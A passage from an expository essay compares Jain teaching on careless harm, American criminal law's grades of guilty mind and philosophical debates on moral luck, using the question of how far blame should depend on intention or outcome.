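However, the person in the opponent's description doesn't kill anyone, so if he still does evil, the reason can't be that somebody died. The phrase "not abstaining" suggests that he does evil because he has never given up violence. On this reading, even a sleeping man who has not hurt anything is at fault, because he hasn't made the commitment that a monk makes. The doctrine is strict, but like the Buddhist one, it doesn't judge people by outcomes.

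### From results to rules

Johnson argues more broadly that the earliest Jain texts judge an act first by its result. On this reading, intention matters beforehand because it can lead a person towards harm or away from it, but once the harm has happened, it no longer affects how much karma the person acquires. If a monk meant well and still crushed a living thing, the harm is evidence that his intention was not good enough.

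The *Dasaveyaliya*, an early Jain text on ascetic conduct quoted in Johnson's *Harmless Souls*, teaches that a monk who walks, stands, sits, eats or speaks carelessly will hurt living beings and acquire bad karma, while one who does these things carefully will not. He must inspect his bowl, cloth, bed and seat, and find a clean spot before disposing of even phlegm. He must not injure any being "either consciously or unconsciously". Johnson infers that there are no accidents for a Jain monk, since all harm comes from carelessness.

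If only careless monks caused harm, judging by outcome and judging by care would always give the same answer. But Jains believe there are souls in the air and the water, so nobody can avoid harming them entirely. Jain authors therefore had to decide what to do about the harm that even a careful monk causes.

In the *Acaranga*, which may be the oldest Jain scripture, a virtuous monk who walks in the prescribed way is still punished in his present life if living beings die through contact with him. A monk who causes such deaths while breaking the rules has to repent and do penance. Johnson reads the passage as meaning that unavoidable harm still has consequences, but they are short-term and the monk can manage them.

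In the *Viyahapannatti*, a later Svetambara scripture, the consequences of unintended harm shrink almost to nothing for a careful monk. Johnson's chapter on *Early Jainism* explains that a monk's action can come from carelessness (*pramada*) or simply from carrying out his duties. If he hurts a small creature while walking as the rules prescribe, he is still acting in agreement with his duties, and the karma he acquires is gone within two samayas, the smallest units of time. A monk who isn't paying attention acquires longer-lasting karma, and so, by definition, does a layperson.

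The scholar Jozef Deleu thought that these cases changed how we should understand the old quarrel with the Buddhists. *Harmless Souls* disagrees, arguing that the monk is treated leniently because he followed the rule, not because he was ignorant. A monk who breaks the rule gets no leniency for failing to see an insect. The Buddhist code, by contrast, excuses a monk who doesn't realise that he is stepping on something alive.

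Jain disciplinary texts also graded penances, and scholars disagree about what the grades mean. For example, a monk who picks up or puts down a stick is innocent if he pays attention and cleans it. If he is negligent, he must do five days of austerity even if no creature is harmed. If he harms a living creature by spitting, he must do months of austerity, and if a creature dies, he loses all his seniority. Colette Caillat took such distinctions as evidence that the Jains measured each offender's responsibility exactly. She concluded that Buddhist complaints about their neglect of intention can't be taken literally. Johnson stresses that the monk with the stick gets a light penance only if nothing was hurt. The example supports both of them to some extent, because carelessness is enough for a penance but harm makes it much heavier.

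### Violence as carelessness

The change is clearest in the *Tattvartha Sutra*, Umasvati's compendium of Jain doctrine, which probably dates from the second or third century CE. It defines violence as taking life through pramada. The word is usually translated as "carelessness," but it is broader than legal negligence. According to Johnson, the *Sarvarthasiddhi*, an early commentary by Pujyapada, explains pramada as passion. Both a murderer and a monk who doesn't look where he is stepping therefore act with pramada.

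The commentator in Vijay K. Jain's translation of the *Tattvartha Sutra* explains that Umasvati mentioned pramada (carelessness) to show that taking life is not wicked in itself. Johnson's chapter *Umāsvāti's Jainism* discusses a verse about a careful monk who puts his foot down just as a small creature gets under it. The creature dies, but the monk acquires no karma at all. But a person who acts carelessly out of passion commits violence even if nothing dies.

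The commentator notes that if carelessness is violence even when everyone survives, it is odd for the definition to mention taking life. He answers that the careless person does destroy life, at least in thought, and also injures himself.

The modern commentary in Sanghavi and Dixit (2000), *Tattvartha Sutra*, goes further and treats the carelessness as the real violence. If someone tries to kill a man and by chance lengthens his life instead, the attempt is still entirely a fault, because its badness doesn't depend on what happens to the victim. Sanghavi and Dixit explain that the definition mentions killing because most people can't give up carelessness all at once; killing is presumably easier to give up first.

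But another of Umasvati's rules does count unintended harm. According to *Tattvartha Sutra (with commentary)*, how much karma flows in depends on the strength of the person's feelings, whether the act was intentional, and the energy behind it, among other things. Sanghavi and Dixit illustrate this with two archers. One sees a deer and shoots it. The other aims at a lifeless target and hits a deer that comes in between. The first acquires more karma, but the second still acquires some, even though, unlike the hunter in the *Sutrakritanga*, he was not trying to kill anything. This is consistent with the verse about the careful monk only if the second archer should have made sure that the way was clear.

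### Kundakunda's careful monk

The Digambara author Kundakunda teaches the same doctrine in verse 3.17 of the *Pravacanasara*. He says that a careless person certainly commits violence, whether the other being lives or dies, while a monk who carefully observes the rules acquires no karma from harm alone. Johnson thinks this undermines the logic of the old system, because if physical harm attracts karmic matter, it should do so every time, and one exception means that something other than harm is responsible. In the next verse, Kundakunda calls the careless monk a murderer of all six classes of living beings and compares the careful one to a lotus, which stays clean on the water.

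The verse seems at first to make obedience to the monastic rules the deciding factor. Johnson explains that for Amritacandra, who wrote a commentary on the work, careless conduct is proof of an impure state of consciousness, and that state is itself the violence. The death of another creature is only its outward expression. Johnson finds as many as three layers of doctrine in this one verse and its commentary. The oldest is the belief that even accidental harm binds karma to the soul. Next came the view that keeping the rules is what matters, followed by Amritacandra's emphasis on state of mind. By this stage the karmic quality of an act depends on intention and attention, much as it does for Buddhists.

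This hardly changed a monk's daily life. Johnson observes that a monk can demonstrate a pure attitude only through pure conduct, so he still had to watch where he stepped. But in Amritacandra's view, a monk's perfect conduct reflects a state of mind he has already reached, whereas Buddhist monks follow their rules to develop the right states of mind.

Johnson's sequence is persuasive, but the dates are uncertain. The verses about the careful monk also appear in Pujyapada's commentary, and A. N. Upadhye, who edited the *Pravacanasara*, suspected they were very old and belonged to both sects. Johnson also acknowledges that an early version of the monks' first vow already covered purely mental acts of violence. So the different standards may have coexisted for a long time, with later authors choosing between them.

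### Whether "outcome-based" is a fair label

Some Jain scholars think that the Buddhists misrepresented their tradition from the start. Bhaskar, in *Jainism in Buddhist Literature*, argues that when Mahavira called bodily acts the worst, he meant "thought converted into action", not bodily action without intention. On this reading, he and the Buddha disagreed in the *Upali Sutta* about whether carrying out a wrong is worse than contemplating it. Bhaskar holds that a burglar who fails deserves punishment as a felon, and that a surgeon who operates skilfully is not responsible if the patient dies.

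This explains the debate with Upali well, since he says that his teacher took intention into account. It is harder to believe that accidents and mistakes were never included, because the *Sutrakritanga* has a category for each. Bhaskar also appeals to Kundakunda, who comes at the end of the development that Johnson describes and may not be a good guide to what Mahavira thought. Caillat claims more modestly that the *Sutrakritanga* passages are "not conclusive". That seems right, since the hunter wanted to kill something and the dreamless man killed nobody.

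Jain ethics in general is better described as a very demanding standard of care, under which the harm itself can add to the burden, than as "outcome-based". The Jains gave five days of austerity to a monk who handled a stick carelessly, even if he hurt nothing. Under a purely outcome-based standard, he would have gone unpunished. "Outcome-based" does describe one strand of the early texts fairly well. In the *Acaranga*, a virtuous monk who has done everything the rules require still bears a consequence for the harm he causes.

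### Monks and householders

Jain laypeople cook, drive cars and run factories, which they couldn't do under the rules for monks. Laypeople who take a formal vow of non-violence promise to give up only the "knowing or intentional" destruction of mobile beings. The monks' vow has no such qualification and covers static beings too. Jain teachers also separate premeditated violence, which they forbid completely, from a lesser kind that happens by accident or in the course of an acceptable occupation. The scholar Padmanabh Jaini gave surgery as an example of such an occupation. Jaini considered a surgeon whose patient dies guilty of the lesser kind of violence, whereas Bhaskar doesn't hold the surgeon responsible at all.

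Johnson argues that Jains in practice have two standards, one for monks and one for laypeople, whereas the usual account has a single standard that laypeople fall short of. Few laypeople today take even the lesser vow. Most express their commitment through a vegetarian diet and through worship, which harms tiny beings because it uses flowers, fruit, water and fire. Bhadrankar Vijay, a revered twentieth-century monk, nevertheless taught that this injury benefits the householder. He compared the householder to a thirsty traveller who digs for water in a dry river bed. A monk may not worship in this way, because for him it would be too violent.

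Johnson's view explains why so many lay Jains don't seem troubled by how much harm they do. But not all the evidence supports it. Johnson recalls a wealthy industrialist who took up the study of Jain texts later in life and agonised in a BBC film over the creatures his factories were harming. Some laypeople also undertake strict fasts for a time, as if their practice differed from the monks' only in degree. And when challenged about their daily activities, lay Jains tend to appeal to the purity of their intentions, which Johnson calls a "proto-Buddhist" solution.

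### Cases that still divide Buddhists and Jains

The Buddhist answers in the table below follow the commentators' analysis of killing and the monastic code. The Jain answers follow the *Viyahapannatti*, the *Tattvartha Sutra* and their later interpreters.

| Case | Buddhist answer | Jain answer |
|---|---|---|
| A man roasts a gourd, believing it is a baby | A bad intention, but not a completed killing | Violence, at least in thought |
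| A man roasts a baby, believing it is a gourd | Not a killing, though perhaps culpable carelessness | Violence through carelessness, but less serious than a knowing killing |
| A careful monk treads on an insect he didn't see | No offence | Karma that disappears almost at once, or none |
| A monk walks carelessly and hurts nothing | At most a minor offence | Violence |

In the first row, later Jains condemn the man with the gourd at least as firmly as the Buddhists do, although the *Sutrakritanga* ridicules the Buddhists for condemning him. In the third row, the two traditions have come close to agreeing. In the last row, the Jains are the stricter side even though nothing happened, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a dispute between intention and outcome.

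Buddhists and Jains still disagree about the baby. Harvey's "culpable carelessness" only qualifies the Buddhist standard, whereas for the Jains carelessness is what makes the killing an act of violence. They would also disagree about how much checking is enough, because a Jain has to look out for many more living beings.

Jain and Buddhist texts also disagree about harm that someone foresees and accepts for a good reason. A Jain householder who prepares food and water for a monk knows that this destroys small lives, and does it out of generosity. The monk can keep his stricter vow only because other people do this harm for him. The Buddha's reason for excusing the monks who burned the forest grove would also excuse the householder, who isn't trying to kill any creature. In Jain doctrine the harm still counts against the householder, though the merit of the gift can outweigh it.

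## How does the law combine a guilty mind with the harm done?

To convict someone of a crime, a prosecutor usually must prove both a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), meaning the state of mind that the offence requires. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, connects the guilty mind with severe punishment, which most societies reserve for people who acted deliberately.

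Many American states take their definitions of a guilty mind from the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Code in 1962 as a model for legislatures, and it has no legal force of its own. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the Code's section on guilty minds was meant to replace words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", with four defined terms.

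The guilty act must be voluntary. Section 2.01 of UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* excludes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep. Failing to act is an offence only if the person had a legal duty to act or the law defining the offence covers omissions. The dreamless man in the *Sutrakritanga*, whom Mahavira considered at fault although he had killed nobody, would not be criminally liable.

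### One death at four levels

Suppose a foreman clearing the roof of a half-demolished building tips half a ton of bricks over the edge, killing a worker in the yard below. His offence depends on which of the four levels in section 2.02 fits his state of mind.

If he tips the bricks because he wants the worker dead, he kills purposely, since the death is his "conscious object". If he has nothing against the worker but sees him standing directly underneath and tips the bricks anyway to avoid falling further behind schedule, he kills knowingly. Killing knowingly requires him to be aware that a death is practically certain. Both killings are murder, a felony of the first degree.

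He kills recklessly if he knows that people cut across the yard at lunchtime and tips the bricks then without looking, because he has consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This is manslaughter, a second-degree felony, or murder if his recklessness shows extreme indifference to human life. He kills negligently if it never occurs to him that anyone might be below, even though a well-trodden path crosses the yard to the canteen. This is negligent homicide, a third-degree felony, according to the homicide provisions in Open Casebook's *Appendix*.

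At both lower levels, his conduct has to be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so an ordinary lapse isn't enough. If he had fenced off the yard, posted a lookout and checked the yard himself, but the bricks killed a boy who had crept in overnight and fallen asleep under a tarpaulin, he would have committed no homicide.

The distinction between purpose and knowledge is close to Duff's between an intended effect and a foreseen side effect. The Code keeps the distinction but treats both purposeful and knowing killings as murder. The distinction matters more for people who help with a crime. According to Just Security, an accomplice generally has to want the crime to succeed, and knowing about it isn't enough. A merchant who sells the foreman a wheelbarrow, knowing what he plans to do with it, is therefore probably not an accomplice to murder.

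Someone who foresees a death may have a good reason for going ahead. Under section 3.02, conduct is justifiable if the person believes it is necessary to avoid a harm greater than the one the law is meant to prevent. The foreman might have a defence if the roof would otherwise have collapsed on twenty people. But the harm still counts, as it does for the Jain householder who prepares a monk's food, because a justification under the Code doesn't remove anyone's right to sue.

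The Code also settles the legal question about the gourd and the baby. A man who roasts a baby, believing it is a gourd, isn't a murderer, but he may be guilty of negligent homicide if the mistake was grossly careless. If he roasts a gourd, believing it is a baby, he is guilty of attempted murder, because section 5.01 covers conduct that would be a crime if the facts were as he believed. A mistake about which person he is killing makes no difference, so the foreman is still guilty of murder if he aims at one worker and kills another.

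### Where the outcome changes the offence

The foreman's state of mind determines which kind of homicide he has committed, but he has committed homicide only if somebody dies. If he aims the bricks at the man he hates and misses, he is guilty only of attempted murder. Buddhist commentators similarly made the victim's death a condition of killing.

In most of the United States, he would then face a lighter maximum sentence. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #13* (2017) lists 36 American jurisdictions that punish most attempts less than the completed crime, and 14 that generally punish them equally. It explains the split by two theories. The "objectivist" theory treats crime as mainly a matter of causing or risking harm, so an offender who does no harm deserves less punishment. The "subjectivist" theory bases punishment on the offender's decision to do harm,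 which is the same whether or not the bricks hit anyone.

The drafters of the Model Penal Code were mostly subjectivists and recommended punishing attempts as severely as completed crimes, except for the gravest felonies, including murder. They made the exception because of deterrence, not because they thought a failed murderer was less wicked. They reasoned that anyone who sets out to commit murder is already ignoring the penalty for murder, so an equally harsh penalty for attempting it would hardly deter anyone else. Hawaii, one of the few states to adopt the general rule, enacted equal grading in 1972, and the commentary in Hawaii State Legislature's *Grading of criminal attempt* gives murder as the only exception.

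Some legislatures don't seem to have followed any theory. The Commission found that in Washington, D.C., the maximum sentence for taking property without right was 90 days, while the maximum for attempting it appeared to be 180. (Case law prevents judges from imposing the longer sentence.) The public does seem to have a consistent view. In one study the Commission cites, participants reduced an offender's liability by at least about 1.7 grades when the crime failed, and they reduced it even for offenders who had done everything they could and failed by chance.

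The outcome matters even more if the foreman is reckless. Schulhofer points out in *Harm and Punishment* that under the Model Penal Code, recklessly creating a risk of serious injury is a misdemeanour. It remains a misdemeanour if someone is hurt, but becomes manslaughter if someone dies. Negligence isn't a crime unless it does harm. Strangely, a foreman who never thought about the yard and killed someone has therefore committed a more serious crime than one who knew people were there, tipped the bricks anyway, and broke somebody's leg.

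Schulhofer found a similar pattern in sentences for careless driving, which brought little or no penalty when nobody was hurt but often five years or more in prison when somebody died. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom Schulhofer quotes, thought that only "a crude retaliation theory" could explain why attempts are punished less than completed crimes. Judges and drafters had widely rejected retaliation as a purpose of criminal law but had mostly kept penalties that depended on the harm done.

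If a foreman recklessly drops bricks into a busy yard and hits nobody, prosecutors generally have to charge reckless endangerment rather than attempted manslaughter. Cahill (2007), in *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and the Design of Criminal Law*, found only one US state, Colorado, that explicitly recognised attempted manslaughter based on recklessness. Courts elsewhere generally reason that attempting a crime means intending to commit it, and that nobody can intend to kill recklessly.

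Cahill isn't convinced by this, because someone who recklessly fires a gun at another person has shown what he is willing to do as clearly as someone who fires it to kill. Colorado's experience doesn't support critics' worry that every dangerous act would become attempted manslaughter. Cahill found sixteen appeal cases there involving convictions for attempted reckless manslaughter or a more serious related crime. Ten were shootings and four were stabbings.

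### Liability without fault

Even the foreman who fenced off the yard, or his employer, could be strictly liable for something. A safety regulation might make it an offence to leave a roof edge without a guard rail, even if thieves took the rail an hour earlier.

Strict liability is also common in civil law, where the usual remedy is compensation. A company that sells a defective hoist may have to compensate the people it injures, however carefully it inspected the hoist, and workers' compensation schemes generally pay a dead worker's family regardless of who was at fault. An ordinary civil negligence claim falls between strict liability and the criminal law, because the family has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, but not that the failure was gross.

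Supporters of strict liability argue that it is often very hard to prove what anyone inside a large firm knew, and that inspectors could hardly enforce safety rules if they had to prove it every time. They also argue that managers who can't plead ignorance have a reason to find out what is happening on their sites. For civil cases, they add that a firm that profits from a dangerous activity can insure against accidents more easily than the victims can.

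The main objection to strict criminal liability is that it punishes blameless people. A conviction is a public statement that someone did wrong, and the man whose guard rail was stolen did nothing wrong. Deterrence is also a weak argument for fining him. He had already taken every reasonable precaution, so the threat of a fine could only push him to take unreasonable ones or give up roof work. That might be worthwhile if the work is dangerous enough, but it doesn't make the fine fairer to him. The objection is much weaker against compensation, which moves a loss from one party to another and need not condemn anyone.

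As a compromise, section 2.05 of the Model Penal Code treats a conviction without proof of fault as only a "violation", a category below crime. A prosecutor who wants a more serious conviction has to prove at least negligence. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* similarly allows a person to be found guilty of a violation, but not a misdemeanour or felony, without any of the four guilty states of mind.

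This is the reverse of the Uttarapathakas' position, since they ignored intention only for the worst acts. But most American states also have a felony-murder rule, which is closer to theirs. If someone dies during a robbery, the robber can be guilty of murder even if the death was a pure accident. Cahill reports that almost all scholars consider this rule improper.

### How courts infer what someone intended

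A foreman on trial for murder has a strong reason to lie about his intentions, unlike the worried monks whose word the Buddha accepted. Jurors therefore have to infer his state of mind from circumstantial evidence, such as whether he had threatened the worker, sent the lookout away, or waited until the worker was directly underneath.

In the law of attempts, inferring intent from conduct is part of the definition. Under section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code, preparing for a crime counts as an attempt only if it strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. Lying in wait for the victim or scouting the planned location can qualify.

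Jurors may also reason that people usually intend the natural and probable consequences of what they do. If a man drops half a ton of bricks on someone's head, it is hard to believe him when he says he expected the victim to survive. But jurors don't have to infer intention this way. Death is also a natural consequence of some reckless acts, so requiring the inference would turn many manslaughters into murders. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge was wrong to tell jurors that the law presumes such an intention, because they might have thought the prosecutor no longer had to prove it.

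The details of someone's conduct can reveal their purpose. Help that is useful only to criminals, for example, is much better evidence of a criminal purpose than help that anyone could have bought. Just Security compares two prosecutions that illustrate the difference. Prosecutors alleged that staff at Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, edited explicit wording out of the advertisements and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's own moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and three more were convicted after a trial. Prosecutors also charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs, alleging that it kept shipping packages for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings. But FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and the Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial.

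Knowledge and recklessness are easier to prove if somebody warned the defendant. In *People v. Knoller*, a California woman's two dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or threatened people or other dogs about thirty times before, and she had ignored advice to muzzle them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, although she hadn't wanted anyone to die. The state's Supreme Court later held that this offence requires defendants to be aware that their conduct endangers another person's life. Courts can also treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, which lawyers call wilful blindness.

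A defendant who was warned of a danger isn't always convicted. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. They argued that executives had known about the design flaw and accepted the danger to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

Negligence is easier to judge because it requires less guesswork about the defendant's mind. The jurors ask what a reasonable person in the foreman's situation would have noticed, and compare that with what he did. This standard can be hard on someone who is slow or inexperienced and was doing his best. The same comparison helps in cases of recklessness, because the more obvious the danger was, the harder it is to believe that the foreman missed it. If he missed it because he had chosen to get drunk, he still counts as reckless under section 2.08.

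### What a company knows

A company has no mind, but American courts can still convict one of crimes that require a guilty mind. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, trace this to a 1909 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a railroad company's criminal liability. They describe two ways to connect a company with a state of mind. The first holds the company responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work, and the second attributes its senior officers' intentions to the company. If a foreman was reckless, his employer might be guilty under the first approach but not the second, because he isn't a senior officer.

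Both approaches work only if at least one person had the guilty state of mind. Suppose an engineer knows that a crane's cable is fraying, and a scheduler knows that people will be working under the crane on Tuesday. Neither knows what the other knows, and the cable snaps that day. Lawyers disagree about whether the company knew it was putting those people in danger.

The leading case for treating a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Banks had to report any cash withdrawal of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jurors that the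 bank's knowledge was the total of what all its employees knew. McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted, but the jury convicted the bank, and the appeals court upheld the conviction.

Without some such rule, a company might protect itself by making sure no single employee knew too much. But the D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected the pooling of knowledge in a civil fraud case, *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The government said a contractor had claimed payment while knowingly breaking rules about conflicts of interest. According to Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010), a law firm's summary, the judges objected to proving guilty knowledge from "scraps of innocent knowledge" held by different officials. They vacated the judgment because, as FindLaw's *US v. Science Apps. Int'l. Corp., No. 09-5385*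 (2010) explains, the statute was meant for false or fraudulent claims, not accidental or negligent breaches of contract.

The two decisions concern different statutes, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the second court's objection seems right in the crane case, where nobody knew that the workers were in danger. The engineer and the scheduler had no reliable way of passing on what they knew. This was a failure of care, which we can call negligence without inventing a person who knew everything. Pooling purposes would be even stranger than pooling knowledge, because two facts can together imply a third, but it is hard to see how several employees' innocent aims could amount to an aim to kill.

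### The legal grades beside the Buddhist and Jain ones

In the table below, the legal answers mostly follow the Model Penal Code. The Buddhist answers follow the rulings for monks, and the Jain answers follow the later texts.

| Case | Criminal law | Buddhist monastic code | Jain doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate killing | Murder | Expulsion | Violence |
| Failed attempt to kill | Attempted murder, usually with a lower maximum sentence | Serious offence, but no expulsion | Violence, and just as much a fault |
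| Death foreseen as certain, but not wanted | Murder, unless justified | Possibly no offence | The harm counts, even if the reason was good |
| Death through unnoticed carelessness | Negligent homicide, if the carelessness was gross | Minor offence | Violence, through carelessness (*pramada*) |
| Carelessness that hurts nobody | Misdemeanour if reckless, usually nothing if negligent | At most a minor offence | Violence |
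| Accident despite proper care | No homicide, though compensation may be due | No offence | Karma that disappears almost at once, or none |

The monastic code is the closer of the two to criminal law, perhaps because it too is a system of penalties. In both, a death can turn a lesser offence into the gravest one, as when someone falls into the pit a monk has dug and dies. They differ most over foreseen side effects. Under the code, the monks who burned the forest grove committed no offence, but if they knew that people inside were practically certain to die, an American prosecutor could charge them with murder.

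The Jain answers depend least on whether anyone was hurt. One practical reason may be that karma attaches to a careless monk whether or not anyone sees him, while a prosecutor would seldom hear about a foreman who forgot to look over the edge but hit nobody.

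## Should blame depend on how things turn out?

Suppose two lorry drivers both forget to get their brakes checked. A child runs out in front of one of them, the brakes fail, and the child dies. The other driver gets home safely. They were equally careless, and neither could control whether a child ran out, yet most people would blame the first driver far more. Philosophers call it moral luck when blame or praise depends on things outside a person's control. Punishing attempted crimes less than completed ones may be another example, although legislators can have reasons for it other than what offenders deserve.

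The driver with bad brakes comes from Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck*. If no child had appeared, the driver would have blamed himself only slightly for the brakes. Another of Nagel's examples makes it harder to put this difference down to shock. Someone leaves a baby in a bath with the water running, remembers, and rushes upstairs. On the way up, they know that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned, and have merely been careless if it hasn't. Because they can work this out before they know the result, Nagel thinks it is a real moral judgment and not a passing feeling.

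Nagel was replying to the British philosopher Bernard Williams. In Williams's version of the case, a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought the driver would feel something a bystander wouldn't, which he called "agent-regret", and might want to make amends to the family. Nagel agrees that the driver will feel terrible, but doesn't count the case as moral bad luck, because the driver has nothing to blame himself for. Williams also imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family in order to paint. Williams thought only success could justify this choice, and the painter couldn't know in advance whether he would succeed.

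These reactions conflict with another belief that most of us hold. If a woman steps on your toes and you find out that somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the idea behind this the "Control Principle", which says that we can assess people morally only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. Two people who differ only in things they couldn't control, like the two careless drivers, should therefore get the same moral assessment.

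### Kant and the spread of luck

Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of the view that results don't matter. He wrote that a good will that made every effort and still achieved nothing would shine like a jewel, and that success could add nothing to its worth. Nagel presumes Kant would have said the same about a bad will. On that view, a would-be murderer who missed because a bird flew into the path of the bullet would be no better than one who succeeded.

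Anyone who agrees with Kant has to explain why the two drivers seem so different. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman separates what people are responsible for from how responsible they are. The first driver is responsible for more things, including a death, but not to a higher degree. Other philosophers think the difference is about evidence. We rarely know how committed someone was to a plan, and success is some sign of commitment, so we may condemn a successful murderer more because we are surer of what he intended. David Enoch compares moral judgment to judging a basketball coach choosing a player for the last shot of a tied game. We can ask whether the coach chose well, given the odds, without knowing whether the ball went in.

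The main difficulty for Kant's view is that luck affects much more than results. Nagel's example is a German who moved to Argentina for business in 1930 and led a harmless life, but would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. Luck also affects people's temperaments and even whether they make a decision, since a coughing fit can stop them. Nagel fears that if we refuse to blame people for anything that depends on luck, we will have nothing left to blame them for.

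Robert Hartman argues that blame should depend partly on results. In his example, three people each plan a murder and have one chance to carry it out. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target shoots, but the bullet hits a bird. Bulls-Eye shoots and kills the intended victim. Hartman thinks Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, although only luck separates them. Since only luck separates Off-Target from Bulls-Eye too, he concludes that Off-Target is probably less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

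One can question the first step of this argument, because Sneezy isn't obviously any better than Off-Target. Circumstances make a clearer difference for the man in Argentina, but he never decided to do anything terrible, whereas all three of Hartman's characters had decided to kill. This gives us some reason to let luck affect blame when it changes what people decide, but not when it changes only what happens afterwards. The answer is incomplete, because we would still have to say exactly where a decision ends and its results begin.

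Michael Otsuka offers a compromise. On his view, nobody is to blame for a result unless they could have avoided blame altogether, so a careful driver who hits a dog is innocent. But someone who chooses to drive recklessly is gambling, and is more to blame if the gamble goes badly. This fits most people's reactions. However, Zimmerman could reply that the reckless driver who kills the dog is responsible for more harm but no more blameworthy. The gambling comparison may be better at showing who should pay for the dog than which driver is the worse person.

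### Adam Smith on punishing results

A generation before Kant, Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that praise and blame must ultimately depend on intention. We can't be blaming the bodily movement, since a man who shoots a bird and a man who shoots a person both pull a trigger, and we shouldn't blame the consequences, since they depend on luck. Smith thought hardly anyone follows this principle in practice, though everyone accepts it in the abstract.

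In Smith's day, a thief caught reaching into someone's pocket for a handkerchief suffered only disgrace, but he could be put to death if he had already taken it. Smith also describes a man who throws a large stone over a wall into a public street without looking, and who he thinks deserves some punishment even if nobody is hurt. Old Scottish law allowed the man's execution if the stone killed someone, which Smith thought too severe but not wholly at odds with our feelings. Executing him when the stone hit nobody would shock everyone, although "the folly and inhumanity of his conduct" would be the same.

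Smith still thought this inconsistency was useful. If people resented bad intentions as much as bad actions, every court would start punishing thoughts and become "a real inquisition". Even careful and innocent people would be in danger, because anyone could suspect them of bad wishes.

This is a good argument against punishing people who have done nothing, but it doesn't support leniency toward a gunman who fires and misses, and Smith didn't think it did. He wrote that the "real demerit" of a failed attempt is the same as that of a successful one, and that attempted murder ought to be a capital crime everywhere. So he defended our habit of judging by results as useful, but didn't claim that it gives people what they deserve.

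Smith also argues that the habit makes people more careful, because they know they will be resented for any harm they cause, even by accident. The psychologists Martin and Cushman (2016) develop a similar idea in *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck*, where they treat punishment partly as a way of teaching. Someone who hurts people through clumsiness may already have good intentions, so punishing only bad intentions would teach them nothing. Punishing the harm gives them a reason to work out what to do differently.

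We could instead punish the carelessness itself, before anybody gets hurt. This would be fairer, and a driver who lost his licence over his brakes would probably get them checked. But most carelessness goes unnoticed until it does harm, so in practice punishment often has to wait until then. That doesn't mean the amount of harm should determine how severe the punishment is. And, as with the stolen guard rail, a driver who had already done everything reasonable would learn nothing useful from a penalty.

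### Separating the act from the agent

Consequentialists think that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, but many of them judge separately whether the agent deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. Some consequentialists say that Alice acted wrongly but call it "blameless wrongdoing", since she meant well and couldn't have foreseen the accident.

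Others avoid calling Alice's act wrong by counting different consequences. The same entry describes a family with some rotten hamburger meat. Carol notices the rot and serves the meat to her children anyway, hoping they won't get sick. Her husband Bob would have noticed it if he had been paying attention. Their son Don doesn't know that rotten meat is dangerous, and feeds it to his little sister. If only intended consequences matter, none of them acts wrongly. If foreseen consequences matter, Carol acts wrongly, and if foreseeable ones matter, so does Bob. Don acts wrongly only if we count whatever was objectively likely to happen.

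The usual objection is that we can't separate wrongness from blame so neatly. *Consequentialism* (2020) considers someone who saves a baby from death without knowing that it is the baby Hitler. It sounds absurd to say that this person acted wrongly, and one explanation is that calling an act wrong implies that the agent is to blame for it. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "wrong", but not to give up the distinction. We can still say both that the rescuer did nothing blameworthy and that it would have been better if the rescue had failed. For a consequentialist, blaming someone is also an act with consequences, so whether to blame the careless driver more depends on the answer to Smith's question about what the practice achieves.

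John Stuart Mill drew a related distinction, claiming that motive has nothing to do with the morality of an action but much to do with "the worth of the agent". Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, gives a more developed version, which separates the permissibility of an act from its meaning, roughly what the agent's reasons for it signify to other people. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, a review of the book, gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the publicity. The tyrant does what he ought to do, but for contemptible reasons.

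Much of this debate is about two bomber pilots described in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009). Each is fighting a just war, and each destroys a military facility and the children's hospital next to it. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees the children's deaths as a side effect. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy into surrender. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it would be very odd to tell a pilot that whether he may drop the bombs depends on the intention he finds when he looks inward. The reasons for and against the bombing seem to lie outside his mind.

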